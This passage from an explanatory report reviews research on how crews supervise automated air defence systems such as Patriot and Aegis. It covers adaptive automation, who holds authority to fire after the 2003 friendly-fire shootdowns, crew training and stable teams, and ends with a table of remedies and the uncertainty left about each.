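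The weakness is that somebody has to write the rule that decides which tracks look unusual, and that rule may miss a friendly aircraft that the computer has confidently labelled a missile. Operators also need to make good use of the point where they can intervene. Olson and Sarter's *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems* (2001) found that time pressure made it harder for airline pilots to notice conflicts in changes that a computer proposed for their approval.

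A related experiment gives some support for letting people choose how much to delegate. In *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision of Multiple Robots*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) had participants supervise up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. Participants performed better when they could both order preset group manoeuvres and direct individual robots than when they could do only one. The game did not test whether people could catch a wrong classification, so it supports the general idea more than its use in Patriot.

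### Adaptive automation

Adaptive automation changes the division of work between operator and system during operation, for instance when the operator's workload or performance changes. To prevent overload, the system might take over identification when a crew has too many tracks. It would then hand the task back when there are few tracks, which is meant to counter the out-of-the-loop problem.

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested the first of these aims in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996). Participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. They also had to detect that system's failures, and at first they often missed them. Some participants then monitored the engines themselves for ten minutes. After the automation resumed, they detected significantly more of its failures than people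 who had relied on it throughout.

The result supports Bainbridge's suggestion of short spells of manual control. A Patriot crew could try this on a quiet watch by switching identification to manual, with the launchers on standby for safety. The disadvantage would be small as long as the crew could return to its normal settings quickly. But the participants in the experiment watched engines for an hour and a half, so the ideal length and frequency of manual spells for an air defence crew are unknown.

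*The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance, situation awareness and workload in a dynamic control task* (Kaber and Endsley, 2004) reports less benefit in a different simulated control task. Performance and situation awareness depended mainly on how much of the task the computer handled. Changing the division of work over time mainly affected workload.

Adaptive automation could also cause the problem that led to the F/A-18 launch. A director who forgets which mode somebody chose earlier may be even more likely to miss a change the computer has just made. If the computer takes over whenever the crew is busy, the crew stops taking part in identification during an attack, when it most needs to know what each track is. Letting the crew approve each change would reduce the confusion but give them another task when they are busiest.

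### Moving the authority to fire

After the second shootdown in 2003, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, withdrew their authority to engage anything, even in self-defence. A battery could then fire only with specific permission from the Air Force controlling authority.

The new rule protects friendly aircraft by adding a second source of information. An Air Force centre knows more about which friendly aircraft are flying and where they should be, so it may catch a wrong label that the battery cannot check. The crew that shot down the Tornado fired in self-defence without asking anyone, which the new rule would have forbidden.

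There may not be enough time to get permission to launch. In the earlier example, the battery had about a minute after the radar first detected a ballistic missile 100 kilometres away. Suppose confirming the track takes 5 seconds, launching takes 3 and the interceptor flies for 15, which leaves 37 seconds to get permission. If reporting the track, checking the air picture and sending back an answer take 40 seconds, permission arrives too late.

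Hawley writes that such a procedure is often impractical against ballistic missiles, and that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Patriot units launched nothing more during that phase of the war, and there were no more ballistic missiles to engage. The lack of further friendly fire is poor evidence that the rule struck the right balance, because the rule was never tested by an attack in which it could have led to deaths.

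In *Controlling armed robots*, a 2011 letter in Armed Forces Journal, Hawley wrote that after accidents with automated weapons, leaders are likely to be shocked and then impose rules so restrictive that the weapon is of little use. He also wrote that the Army was slowly moving away from using Patriot in fully automatic mode.

One compromise, which the Army's 2020 manual allows, is to require permission to engage aircraft but not missiles. This saves time against missiles, which leave the least time to respond. But the extra check then depends on the computer labelling the target correctly, so it would not have protected either of the aircraft lost in 2003, which the computer had labelled as missiles.

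The check could also start earlier. A satellite or distant radar may detect a ballistic missile soon after launch, which could give the controlling authority several minutes instead of one. The authority could then authorise the battery to fire before the battery's own radar detects the missile. This would keep the second source of information without the delay, but only while the communication links work.

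### Stable crews and voiced doubt

Hawley also wants Patriot units to become more like high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous, unpredictable work with few serious accidents. He takes the idea from the management researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, and gives air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks as examples. People in these organisations stay alert to small signs of trouble and try to correct errors before they grow. In 2017 Hawley did not think Patriot units met this standard.

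The evidence comes mostly from studying organisations with good records, so it is hard to tell whether these habits caused them. Scott Sagan examined the safety of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found more support for Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which Hawley also accepts. The two positions are compatible if good habits make accidents rarer without eliminating them.

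Organisations known for high reliability also have accidents. Carrier flight decks are a standard example of such organisations, but within five months of the *Gettysburg* shootdown, the carrier *Harry S. Truman* lost one fighter overboard while sailors were towing it and another after a failed landing.

There is better evidence for keeping crews together. In the NASA study *Crew Factors in Flight Operations III* (1986), Foushee, Lauber and colleagues tested airline crews in a simulator. Crews who had just finished several days of flying together were more tired than rested crews, but generally performed better. The researchers attributed this mainly to the crews' recent experience as a team. In the group that tried the Patriot trainer, 11 of the 20 soldiers had been in their current assignment for six months or less. Longer assignments would give crews more time to learn how their colleagues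 work, but the Army would have to change how it promotes and moves soldiers.

Airlines developed crew resource management, which trains crews to share information, divide work and challenge a captain's mistake. Drzymala and colleagues recommend it for Patriot. *Team Training in the Skies* (2001), a review of 58 studies by Salas, Burke and colleagues, found that such training generally improved learning and behaviour, but could not establish whether it prevented accidents.

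When an air defence operator raises a doubt about a target, the crew has to check it quickly. Aboard *Vincennes*, the crew was warned that the track might be an airliner but made no quick check. If it had practised answering doubts like this by reading out the aircraft's altitude twice, ten seconds apart, it would have learned that the aircraft was climbing. A fixed check also keeps one nervous operator from holding up a launch indefinitely.

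On *Gettysburg*, the watch never heard about the IFF faults, and the crew had barely trained with its group. The accident suggests what can happen without these habits, but one accident cannot show which of them mattered most.

### Which remedies researchers have tested

| Remedy | Basis for it | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| TADMUS display | Experiment with eight expert Navy teams | Whether it reduces attacks on harmless aircraft |
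| Periods of manual work under adaptive automation | Laboratory experiments | Whether it works for air defence crews |
| Crew resource management | Many studies, mainly in aviation | Whether it prevents accidents |
| Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer | One trial based mainly on soldiers' own ratings | Whether it improves decisions |
| Patriot training reforms after 2003 | Adopted without published test results | Whether crews catch more errors |
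| Air Force authority over Patriot launches | Adopted after the second shootdown without a published test | How many missiles the delay would let through |
| Newer Patriot display | Adopted, with unpublished manufacturer's tests | Whether it helps crews notice wrong labels |
| More decision leverage points in Patriot | Proposed, with indirect support from other tasks | Whether crews can use them in time |
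| Direct measures of supervisory skill | Proposed after interviews | Whether they predict performance in combat |
| High-reliability practices in Patriot units | Proposed from case studies of other organisations | Whether the Army can sustain them |

The Army could still test the measures it has already adopted by putting crews with different rules or displays through the same realistic simulated attacks. Evaluators would need to count both the friendly aircraft each crew engaged and the missiles it let through, because if they counted only the friendly aircraft, a rule that stopped crews from firing would look like a complete success.
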